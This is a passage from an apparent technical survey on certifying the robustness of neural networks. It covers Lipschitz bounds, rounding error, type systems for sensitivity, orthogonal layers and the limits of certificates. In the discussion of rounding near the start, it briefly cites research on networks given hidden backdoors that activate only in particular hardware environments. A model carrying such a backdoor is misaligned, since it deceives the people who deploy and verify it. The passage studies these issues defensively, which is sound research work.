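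On four of the five sets, accounting for rounding lowers the verified accuracy of Murray's method by less than 3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it removes more than half of the verified accuracy, and the measurements recover over half of that loss. CIFAR-10 has longer input vectors and a smaller radius, so the rounding terms are larger relative to L · ε. On average, they are slightly larger than L · ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8% of L · ε on the 62-class EMNIST set. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since both sets use the same architecture.

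The comparison favours ERAN in two ways. ERAN works with L∞ perturbations, so Murray gave it a smaller region that fits inside his L2 ball. The "rounded" column also comes from a modified version of ERAN that underestimates the rounding error. The released version's 32-bit analysis verified at most 0.02% of the images on every set except the digits. However, the networks were trained with a method that keeps global Lipschitz bounds small, which favours Murray's certifier. His certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while ERAN took 92 to 547 on a graphics processor.

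Neither tool certified anything with 16-bit numbers. Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found earlier. It also certified nothing for the networks with large added constants, which is the safe answer because their rounding errors are so large.

Murray proved his theory in the theorem prover Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes standard rounding rules, which hardware doesn't always follow. He cites Szász and colleagues (2025), who gave networks hidden backdoors that activate only in a particular execution environment, such as one that adds numbers in a different order or with a different precision. Murray's error bound holds for every order of addition, but it doesn't cover specialised hardware that merges several operations into one, and a certificate for 32-bit numbers doesn't apply to a copy of the network that uses 16-bit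 numbers.

Many other verifiers, including Marabou and the main CROWN tool, assume exact arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

### Types that track rounding

A type system can do the bookkeeping for rounding errors too. Kellison (2025), in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, presents two languages for this. One of them, NumFuzz, adds rounding errors to Fuzz's types. A program with the type

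`exp2 : f64 → M[1.11e-16] f64`

takes a 64-bit number and returns another whose relative rounding error is at most 1.11 · 10⁻¹⁶. Here, `exp2` approximates 2ˣ with a polynomial. If another function requires an argument of type `f64 → M[2.17e-19] f64`, the checker rejects `exp2`, because its error bound is too large.

Sensitivities determine how errors accumulate. If f produces an error of at most a, and g has sensitivity t and adds an error of at most b, then g(f(x)) has an error of at most t · a + b. This is essentially the rule behind Murray's bound D.

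NumFuzz measures relative error between positive numbers using relative precision, |ln(x/x′)|. This metric makes multiplication easy to type because ln(x · y) = ln x + ln y, so multiplying two variables has sensitivity 1 to each of them. Under Fuzz's ordinary metric, the sensitivity would be ∞. Squaring has sensitivity 2, so if a program squares a number twice and rounds after each step with error u, the final error is at most 2u + u = 3u.

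Subtraction has no finite sensitivity under this metric because it magnifies relative changes without limit as the two numbers get closer. For example, 1.001 − 1 is 0.001. If the first number changes to 1.0011, a relative change of about 0.01%, the result becomes 0.0011, a change of 10%. Networks subtract constantly because about half of their weights are typically negative. Murray avoids this problem by bounding absolute errors, but then he needs a range for every layer.

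Kellison's other language, Bean, tracks backward error, which is how much one would have to change the input for the exact program to return the computed output. For instance, if a computer returns (x + y) · 1.0001 instead of x + y, the result is the exact sum of x · 1.0001 and y · 1.0001, so the backward error is 0.01% for each input. Multiplying a backward error by the program's sensitivity gives a bound on the ordinary error, which is the distance between the computed output and the correct one, so the two kinds of type complement each other.

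For some programs, no change to the input would make the exact output match the rounded one. Suppose a program returns both x/3 and x/7. The exact results always have the ratio 7 to 3, but rounding each separately usually breaks this ratio, so no single value of x gives both rounded results. Bean's types therefore strictly limit how often a program may use a value. In a neural network, every input contributes to many neurons, and each neuron rounds separately. Kellison also notes that, in general, one can't derive a program's backward error from the backward errors of its parts, which is what a type system needs to do.

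Size is another obstacle. According to Kellison, existing tools that bound rounding errors automatically have trouble with more than a few hundred operations, and most can't handle loops or branches. NumFuzz's prototype is often much faster than these tools. But a single layer that turns 784 numbers into 100 already contains 78,400 multiplications, so checking them one at a time would be impractical. It would be more practical to treat the whole layer as a trusted primitive and take its error bound from Murray's formulas. In the illustrative notation, the first layer of the two-layer network could then have the type

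`Tensor [2] in L2, length at most 2.5  →  Tensor [2] in L2, with sensitivity 1.415, rounding error at most 0.000001`

for 32-bit numbers. The sensitivity is √2 rounded up. The rounding error is valid only for the stated input length and number format, so the checker would have to keep track of both when it combines layers.

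## How loose are the bounds, and what accuracy do tight ones cost?

A certified radius is a margin divided by a sensitivity, so overestimating the sensitivity tenfold makes the radius ten times too small. The error can be far larger in deep networks. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, cite experiments in which the product of the layers' sensitivities overestimated the network's sensitivity by factors from about 100 to more than 10²⁰.

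The composition rule multiplies the sensitivities of the layers, so in a deep network a small change in every layer's sensitivity has a large effect on the bound. If 100 layers each have sensitivity 1.1, the bound is 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. At 1.01 each it is about 2.7, and at 1 each it is 1. Researchers therefore either analyse several layers together or build networks in which every layer has sensitivity 1.

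### Where the excess comes from

The product of the layers' sensitivities is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most to the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has L2 sensitivity 2, so the product is 4. Together they return every vector unchanged, so their true sensitivity is 1, and it is still 1 with a ReLU in between. For ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million. Kuang and colleagues prove that if a stack of linear layers computes the identity, the product equals 1 only when each layer stretches all directions equally.

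With ReLU, the biases also affect the Lipschitz constant, because they determine which neurons are on at the same time. Take a network with one input, 100 hidden neurons and one output. All first-layer weights are 1, and half the second-layer weights are 1 and half are −1. Both layers have spectral norm √100 = 10, so the product is 100. If every neuron switches on at x = 0, their contributions cancel and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the neurons with positive output weights switch on at 0 and the others at 1, the slope between 0 and 1 is 50. Both networks have the same weights, so any valid bound that ignores the biases must be at least 50 for both.

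One can move a factor from a neuron's incoming weights and added constant to its outgoing weights, as Tobler and colleagues did for whole layers. This changes the spectral norms but not the function. Kuang and colleagues prove that such rescaling can make the product of these norms arbitrarily large. It can also make the product smaller, so they search for the best scaling factors.

### Analysing layers together

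LipSDP, a method from 2019, bounds a network's L2 sensitivity with a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem in which a matrix M must stay positive definite (vᵀMv > 0 for every nonzero vector v). A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, so if its input changes by d and its output by z, then z · (d − z) ≥ 0. LipSDP combines these inequalities for all neurons into one large matrix condition, which captures some of the cancellation that the product misses. Like the product, it ignores the added constants.

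The large condition becomes expensive to solve as networks get deeper. ECLipsE, by Xu and Sivaranjani, replaces it with a sequence of small ones. Kuang and colleagues compared it with the product on a three-layer digit network with 100 neurons per layer:

| Method | L2 sensitivity | Time | What a type checker would verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 26.78 | not reported | One norm per layer |
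| Product after rescaling the neurons | 21.94 | 31 s | One norm per layer of the rescaled network |
| ECLipsE | 17.88 | 4 min 46 s | One matrix condition per layer |

Rescaling alone gives more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time. It also fits the composition rule, because it amounts to choosing a different ruler for the hidden values. In the example with doubling and halving, one can measure a change in the hidden values (h₁, h₂) as √((h₁/2)² + (2h₂)²). In illustrative notation, the first layer then has the type

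`Tensor [2] in L2 → Tensor [2] in L2 with weights (1/2, 2), with sensitivity 1`

ReLU and the second layer also have sensitivity 1 when distance is measured this way, so the product of the sensitivities is 1 instead of 4. Fuzz's scaled types can already do the same for L1 distances.

ECLipsE can be read in the same way, although Xu and Sivaranjani don't present it as a type system. For each hidden layer i, it computes a matrix Mᵢ, and one can measure a change z in that layer's output as √(zᵀMᵢz). Let u be the change in the layer's input, Wᵢ its weights, and Λᵢ the diagonal matrix of positive numbers that the optimisation chose. Then

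uᵀMᵢ₋₁u − zᵀMᵢz ≥ zᵀΛᵢ(Wᵢu − z) ≥ 0.

The first inequality follows from the formula for Mᵢ, and the second from the slope of ReLU. Each layer therefore has sensitivity 1 when its input and output are each measured by their own matrix, and only the last layer contributes a different number. A checker could verify these conditions one layer at a time without trusting the solver, just as Lean checks imported certificates. The types would have to contain whole matrices, and a linear layer and its ReLU would need a joint rule, because ReLU alone can increase a length measured by a matrix that isn't diagonal.

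Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large condition holds exactly when the sequence of small ones does, so a LipSDP result can also serve as evidence for layer-by-layer checking. Methods that search the whole network for its exact constant don't support such checking, because they produce no statement about individual layers.

The local version, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, produced the largest ratios. Xu and Sivaranjani tested it on random networks with 30 to 70 layers, within L2 distance 1 of a fixed input. LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit unless they split the network into groups of ten layers and multiplied the groups' bounds. The local bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than this product on one 40-layer network, and more than 10⁹ times smaller on one 60-layer network. However, these ratios compare a bound near one point with a bound for all inputs, and the networks were almost flat near that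 point.

The gain was smaller on a trained network. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, the product of the norms was 236. Across 20 test images, the average certified radius from local bounds was 6.14 times the average from the product. However, a type based on one of these local bounds would cover only inputs in the region around one image.

### Layers with sensitivity 1

A network designer can avoid most of this analysis by choosing layers that don't stretch anything. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I, and it then preserves the L2 length of every vector. A stack of such matrices does too, so the product of their norms is exactly right. Brau and colleagues group the ways to obtain these layers by where training imposes the constraint:

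- **In the loss.** Training adds a penalty for the distance between WᵀW and I. This brings the matrix close to orthogonal but guarantees nothing, so someone still has to bound its norm afterwards.
- **In the layer.** A formula turns any matrix θ of trainable numbers into an orthogonal one, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). In two dimensions, this gives a rotation. The layer has sensitivity 1 for every θ, so its type stays valid after further training.
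- **In the optimiser.** Each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. The layer is an ordinary matrix multiplication, and a checker can bound its norm once training ends.

The functions between the linear layers also affect how tight the bound is. ReLU shortens a change whenever a neuron is off. GroupSort instead sorts the values within small groups, which changes only their order. Kuang and colleagues replace each number x with the pair (cos x, sin x). The pair's slopes are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add to 1, so small changes keep their length.

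Even when the sensitivity is tight, training has to make the margins large enough. Under L2, a perturbation of size ε changes the margin between two scores by at most √2 · L · ε for a network with sensitivity L, so the margin at each image has to exceed that value. A common method subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score during training, which pushes the network toward larger margins. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary classifier had a margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but the margin fell to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network with sensitivity 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph.

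Randomised smoothing gives a known sensitivity without constraining any layer. It repeatedly adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input and records how often the classifier predicts each class. If p is the exact probability of a class under this noise, then Ψ⁻¹(p) has L2 sensitivity 1/σ for any original classifier, where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the top two classes, the certified radius is 0.64. A type system could treat smoothing as a trusted primitive that takes a function with infinite sensitivity and returns one with sensitivity 1/σ. But a program can only estimate p from a finite number of runs, so the certificate holds only with high probability, and every prediction takes many runs.

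### Verified accuracy on images

Even without rounding, verified robust accuracy in Murray's comparison was about 95% on handwritten digits at L2 radius 0.3 and 36% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141.

Size was one obstacle to improvement. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights, and that larger ones soon stopped improving. Keeping large matrices orthogonal also took a lot of computation. LipNeXt makes two changes to reach between 1 and 2 billion weights.

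The first is a training step that needs less computation. LipNeXt updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A, so the result is also orthogonal. Training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series for exp(A), such as I + A + A²/2, are enough. The errors accumulate, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data.

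LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels of the image one position left, right, up or down and leave the rest in place. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on one channel, with wraparound at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

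On ImageNet at L2 radius 1, LipNeXt raised verified robust accuracy by up to 8% over earlier networks with Lipschitz bounds. Accuracy was still rising with model size at the largest sizes tested.

A radius of 1 is small for such images. A 224-by-224 colour image contains 150,528 numbers. If they range from 0 to 1, a perturbation of L2 size 1 spread evenly changes each one by 0.0026, less than one step on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacks in VanillaBench may change every number by four steps, which gives an L2 size of about 6, so a certificate at radius 1 doesn't cover all of these attacks.

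More training data also improves verified robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues report that adding artificially generated images raised it by up to 8%. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5%, so each further gain of that size takes more new data than the last.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to constrain because ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, used the modified attention and averaged residual connections from the work on the modular norm. They removed layer normalisation and limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. The accuracy below is the share of tokens the network predicted correctly, and the sensitivities use the RMS norm.

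| Network | Text | Bound on sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million weights | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million weights | Internet | below 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million weights | Internet | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Unconstrained baseline | Internet | none | 39.4% |

One hundred layers, each with a sensitivity of about 440, would give a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A type with this bound would be true but useless, since a margin of 10 would give a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³.

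The bound is probably a poor guide to the network's real behaviour. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained baseline. Newhouse and colleagues composed the bound from bounds on the network's parts, so the experiment can't show whether accurate language models need a large Lipschitz constant or only have a large product of bounds. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

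### Do small constants limit accuracy?

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, argued that bounding the norms of a network's layers restricts what it can compute. Their example is |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but which a plain ReLU network can't compute if the product of its layers' norms is 1.

Under L2, the reason is that the slope of |x| has size 1 on both sides of 0, so every layer has to pass on the full length of any change in x. Every ReLU that receives part of the change must therefore be on for both signs of x. But a network in which these ReLUs are always on is linear in x, and |x| isn't. In the usual construction, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product of the layers' L2 norms is √2 · √2 = 2.

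Sorting removes the problem:

1. Map x to (x/√2, −x/√2), which preserves lengths.
2. Sort the pair in descending order, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Subtract the second number from the first and divide by √2, which gives |x|.

Every step has sensitivity 1. A residual layer works with ReLU too, since x − 2 · ReLU(x) = −|x|, which has sensitivity 1. The ordinary residual rule would give this layer a bound of 1 + 2 = 3, so a type system would need it as a trusted primitive. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that both designs can approximate any single-output function with sensitivity 1 on a bounded region. They consider the question open for functions with several outputs, such as the scores of a classifier.

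*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a different reason to expect a tradeoff between tight bounds and accuracy. Suppose a model with p weights fits n noisy examples, each with d input numbers, more closely than the noise should allow. If the inputs are spread out in all d dimensions, the model's Lipschitz constant is at least roughly √(nd/p). For 60,000 digit images with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million, so a model with 470,000 weights would need a constant of around 10, and a constant near 1 would take about 47 million weights. Real images vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the actual requirement is probably lower. The result allows small constants but requires many more weights to reach them, which is consistent with LipNeXt's steady gains with size.

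Béthune and colleagues (2022), in *Pay Attention to Your Loss*, argued that a small sensitivity doesn't limit a classifier's accuracy. If a network's scores have sensitivity L, dividing the scores by L gives sensitivity 1 and leaves every label unchanged. This is compatible with Bubeck and Sellke's result, which concerns models that must reproduce label values of a fixed size, such as 1 and −1.

Dividing a network's scores by a constant divides its bound and its margins by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same. If the accurate transformer's scores were divided by 10²⁶⁴, it would have a bound of 1 and still predict 39.4% of the tokens correctly. Accuracy at a given bound therefore means little without the margins. The relevant loss is the drop in accuracy when a network has to keep its labels stable within a useful radius.

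Béthune and colleagues trace much of this trade-off to the training loss. The usual loss is lower when the differences between scores are larger, but a small sensitivity limits those differences, so a network can have a high loss even when its labels are right. Dividing the scores by an adjustable temperature before computing the loss changes how strongly training favours large differences. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures improve verified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unaltered images.

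Later experiments fit this account. Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with six methods and ten bounds between 10 and 100. For their own method, the training loss was about 65,000 times higher at the tightest bound than at the loosest. Test accuracy still stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and bound.

Their method adds the plain product of norms to the training loss as a penalty. Combined with the sine and cosine layers, it reached the lowest training loss at seven of the ten bounds, ahead of methods based on semidefinite programs. In a large network, many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, and the penalty steers training towards those for which the product is tight. A type checker could then use the simple composition rule and still get a good bound.

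Newhouse and colleagues found a similar result on CIFAR-10. Two small networks, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, both classified about 45% of unaltered images correctly. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks on 2,000 test images grew stronger. Rescaling the scores alone couldn't have achieved this. These bounds use the RMS norm. With 3,072 inputs and 10 scores, a bound of 15.2 corresponds to an L2 sensitivity of about 0.87, so bounds from different papers aren't comparable without conversion.

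A small constant reduces accuracy more directly when the size of the output matters. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it, so one can't simply divide its output by L. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders for digits with sensitivity at most 1, measured in a norm that training could adjust. Most of the methods did no better than principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear technique. The sine and cosine network had 12–24% less error than PCA under the same constraint, so at least part of the other networks' extra error came from their layers and training rather than from the constant itself.

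## What does a well-typed model still not guarantee about its predictions?

Sensitivity types bound how far a classifier's scores can move, but people act on its labels. The classifier chooses a label by returning the position of the highest score, an operation called argmax. Argmax has infinite sensitivity because an arbitrarily small change can reverse the order of the top two scores when they are nearly equal, which changes the label.

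No useful classifier can keep its label stable around every input. Lower sensitivity or larger margins can only move the boundaries between labels away from typical images. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* notes an exception, in which a strip of width ε separates any two classes and either label counts as correct within the strip.

### An output for "not certified"

Leino and colleagues create such a strip by adding an output ⊥, meaning "not certified". The classifier returns a class if the input passes the margin check and ⊥ otherwise. They prove that if the check uses radius ε/2, two inputs within distance ε of each other never receive different classes. If both inputs receive a class, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so both certificates cover it. The network gives that point only one label, so the two classes must be the same.

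For example, take a network with one input x and the scores x and −x. The margin is 2|x| and has sensitivity 2, so the check at radius 0.1 requires 2|x| > 0.2. Every input from −0.1 to 0.1 gets ⊥, and any two inputs assigned different classes are more than 0.2 apart.

An arbitrarily small change can still turn a 7 into ⊥, so the classifier has infinite sensitivity if ⊥ is at a fixed positive distance from every class. If instead ⊥ is at distance 0 from every class and different classes are at distance 1 from each other, the classifier has sensitivity 1/ε, because inputs with different classes are more than ε apart. But then 7 and 9 are each at distance 0 from ⊥ and at distance 1 from each other, which violates the triangle inequality that the soundness proof for Fuzz relies on.

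The choice also restricts the code that uses the label. A function with finite sensitivity must map values at distance 0 to results at distance 0. If its results are ordinary numbers, it must return the same number for 7, ⊥ and 9. A program that converts a road sign's label into a speed therefore can't have finite sensitivity, unless it can also return ⊥ instead of a speed.

Abstaining also makes a classifier less useful. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) counts an error only when the classifier returns a wrong class, so a classifier that always abstains makes no errors. According to the paper, settings that prevent wrong answers on altered inputs can also cause many abstentions on natural ones. Murray's CIFAR-10 classifier had a verified robust accuracy of about 36%, so with the extra output it would return ⊥ or a wrong class for the other 64% of images. An attacker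 who can't change a label may still be able to force ⊥, so the surrounding system needs a safe response to it.

### Stable but wrong

A function that labels every photograph "cat" has sensitivity 0, and its label is stable at any radius. More realistically, a network can assign the wrong label to a photograph with a large margin. The certificate then has a large radius and proves that every image within that radius gets the same wrong label.

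Verified robust accuracy excludes stable but incorrect predictions by counting only correctly classified images, but this requires a test set with known labels. For a new photograph, the certificate shows only that the predicted label is stable.

A type that guaranteed correct labels would need a formal definition of what it labels, such as a picture of a 7. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues (2020) point out in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks* that developers tend to use neural networks precisely where nobody can write such a definition. Robustness can be defined without one, so it serves as a substitute for correctness.

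### When the label should change

A certificate assumes that every image within its radius has the same true class. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption on handwritten digits. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, but models that were too robust still classified it as a 3. This is an invariance-based adversarial example, the paper's term for an input altered so that its true class changes but the model's prediction does not.

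To find such images, their program took a test digit and searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then used the difference between the two to alter the original within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

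| Largest change per pixel (L∞) | Altered by | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at L∞ radius 0.4. On 100 images that a program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the labels people gave the altered images only 63% of the time. On images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificates is correct, but the certificates cover images that people read as a different digit.

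On the program's successful alterations at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people in 51% of cases, while five networks designed for robustness agreed in 8% to 27%. Training for larger radii reduced agreement, and even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these alterations than the undefended one.

Tramèr and colleagues explain the tradeoff using the distance from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the certified radius is larger than this distance, the certificate covers an image whose label should change. If the radius is smaller, it may leave out more distant images of the same digit, and the network may misclassify those. A single radius avoids both errors only if every image of the same class is closer than every image of another class.

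Choosing a better metric for the type doesn't avoid this problem. If a metric met the condition, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image correctly, because each image could take the label of the closest example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a metric is as hard as solving the classification task.

A network can be this insensitive and still score well on a test set because the test images are unusually uniform. The digits in the standard collection are centred and upright, so the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel barely affect that number. This count would probably be of little use for identifying digits in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

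These results are for large perturbations of simple images. Murray's digit certificates cover an L2 radius of 0.3, and changing one pixel by 0.4 exceeds that. For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, far beyond the radius of 1 in LipNeXt's tests. However, they warn that a small perturbation can hide a small object. They also cite work in which changes of 32 steps out of 255 per pixel moved CIFAR-10 images from one class towards another. Some defences aim for robustness to changes of that size.

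### Sentences and vectors

A language model converts text into vectors with an embedding function, but only some vectors correspond to text. Most small changes to a sentence's vector therefore don't produce another sentence, whereas almost any small change to an image produces another image. A robustness certificate for the region around one sentence's vector can cover infinitely many vectors and no other sentence.

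Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this problem with classifiers that must recognise certain questions. One example is a chatbot that has to disclose that it isn't human, however the user asks. They measured two things:

- **Verifiability** is the share of regions in which a verifier proves that the label is constant.
- **Generalisability** describes how well the regions capture new sentences with the same meaning.

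When the regions were balls or cubes of a fixed size around each vector, small ones were easy to verify but contained few or no new sentences. Larger ones contained more sentences but were harder to verify.

Their alternative starts with variants of each sentence that are meant to keep its meaning. A program generates these by changing characters, replacing words or rephrasing the whole sentence. The embedding function converts the variants to vectors, and a box encloses them. The researchers rotate the box to fit the vectors more closely, because computing the tightest convex shape, which would be more precise, is infeasible in so many dimensions. A refinement type could describe the rotated box as easily as a ball, because the box is a list of linear inequalities.

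These boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than the balls and cubes. After comparing volumes, Casadio and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the boxes' size and partly to their shape. They also found that training networks against the worst vectors in the boxes worked better than adding the variants to the training data or training against the worst vectors in ordinary balls. The benefit therefore came from the information about meaning, not just from extra or harder examples.

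A verified box can still contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. For example, the language model Vicuna rephrased the user question "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding function places this sentence inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the classifier misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the frequency of such embedding errors alongside the verification results. Because the embedding function has no inverse, nobody can work out from a box which sentences it contains.

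### The embedding gap and the data manifold

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the embedding gap as a general problem for programs that contain neural networks. Such a program converts an object into a vector, runs the network and converts the result back. A proof about the whole program then takes three steps:

1. Prove a property of the network on vectors.
2. Show that it implies a property of the network together with the two conversions.
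3. Show that this implies the required property of the whole program.

Verifiers usually handle only the first step. Suppose a program encodes the answer "yes" on a form as 0 and "no" as 1. To save time, verifiers often allow every number between 0 and 1, so they also check values like 0.97, which no answer can produce. Checking only 0 and 1 would be exact, but each additional choice of this kind makes verification much slower. Vehicle lets users include the conversions in the specification.

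The composition rule for sensitivities can partly account for numerical conversions. If a program divides every pixel value by 0.25 before passing the image to the network, that step has sensitivity 4, so a certified radius of 0.5 for the network is only 0.125 for the original image. A type for the network alone would omit this factor.

It is also difficult to decide which inputs a guarantee should cover. The data manifold is the set of inputs that a network will receive in use, usually a small part of all possible tensors. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only this set, because there is no reason to require particular behaviour elsewhere. In most cases, however, the set has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training inputs.

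These regions may not include a new photograph that looks unlike any training image. A global sensitivity type covers all tensors, including random static, but its bound may be much larger than real images require.

### Distances between properties

One response to these gaps is to measure changes in the properties of data instead of in the raw values. Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity*, choose a property P of the inputs and a property Q of the outputs, and require that

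d(Q(f(x)), Q(f(x′))) ≤ k · d(P(x), P(x′)).

Their example is a simple malware detector that counts how often the byte "a" occurs in a file. Property P ignores the order of the bytes, so the files "ab" and "ba" are at distance 0, although turning one into the other takes two edits. Property Q records only which band the count falls into, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Inserting, deleting or replacing one byte changes the count by at most 1, which moves the result by at most one band. The bands are 10 apart, so the detector satisfies the condition with k = 10.

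The property P has to suit the program. If P kept only a file's length, a file of ten "a"s and a file of ten "b"s would be at distance 0, but their counts fall into different bands, so no finite k would work. A P that ignored byte order would also fail for a detector that counts the sequence "ab", because reordering the bytes can create or destroy that sequence.

For a fixed choice of properties, the condition is ordinary Lipschitz continuity with a specially designed distance. Campion and colleagues keep the property and the distance separate so that users can change one without changing the other and can relate the condition to other program analyses. They require only that every value be at distance 0 from itself, which allows the distances for ⊥ described earlier.

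However, the bounds no longer always compose. Suppose another program uses the detector's exact count. Counts of 3 and 8 are in the same band, so they are equal under the detector's guarantee, but the second program's outputs for them may be very different. The composition rule therefore requires a finite number t such that distances in the property the second program uses are at most t times those in the property the first program guarantees. The combined constant is then k₁ · t · k₂. No such t exists in this example. If both programs use the same property, t is 1 and the constants multiply as usual.

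Branches and loops need conditions too. The rule for branches combines the constants of the two arms in a way that depends on the distance. For ReLU, Campion and colleagues track which signs (negative, zero or positive) occur in a set of possible values. Their rules add the constants of the two arms and give 2, although the true constant is 1. This is better than the ∞ that Fuzz assigns to the same branch, but it covers only signs, not how far the output moves. For loops, the user has to cap the number of passes or show that the distance behaves well in the limit. Without a cap, the constant may still be infinite.

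The method doesn't give useful classifiers a stable label everywhere either. Campion and colleagues prove that the condition with k = 0 holds exactly when no finite perturbation changes the observed class. All images are a finite distance apart under the usual norms, so a classifier that met this condition would have the same observed class for every image. The method also requires someone to define the relevant property. This is possible for byte counts, but defining it for pictures of digits would mean solving the classification task itself.

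### Bounds for most pairs of inputs

Mangal and colleagues keep the usual norms but no longer require the bound to hold for every pair of inputs. They assume a probability distribution over inputs and draw x and x′ from it independently. A network f is probabilistically Lipschitz if, among pairs at most r apart,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k · ‖x − x′‖

holds with probability at least 1 − q, where q is the permitted failure rate. With q = 0 and no limit on r, this becomes the ordinary sensitivity bound, apart from pairs that have probability 0.

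They argue that ordinary networks rarely have a small global sensitivity, while local guarantees don't apply to inputs that nobody has checked. Networks built from layers with sensitivity 1 have since weakened the first argument, but the distribution also defines the data manifold mathematically, as the inputs that a generative model produces. A generative model turns random numbers into realistic data, such as images of digits.

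Their algorithm, PROLIP, examines one box of these random numbers at a time:

1. It computes a lower bound on the probability that the random numbers fall in the box.
2. It finds a larger box that contains every image the generative model can produce from them.
3. It computes an upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant in that larger box.

If the Lipschitz bound for a box is at most k, a search program adds the box's probability to a running total and continues until the total is high enough. Boxes make the probabilities easy to calculate, but covering enough of the total probability can be difficult when the model uses many random numbers. If it draws 100 from a standard normal distribution, the box in which each lies between −2 and 2 contains less than 1% of the total probability. Mangal and colleagues implemented PROLIP and measured how much computation it needs, but they only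 sketched the search.

The guarantee depends on how well the generative model represents real inputs. If the model never produces blurred digits, for example, the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The bound can also fail for a small share of image pairs. That may be acceptable when images vary randomly, but not when an attacker chooses them, because the attacker can look for those pairs or use images that the model would never generate.
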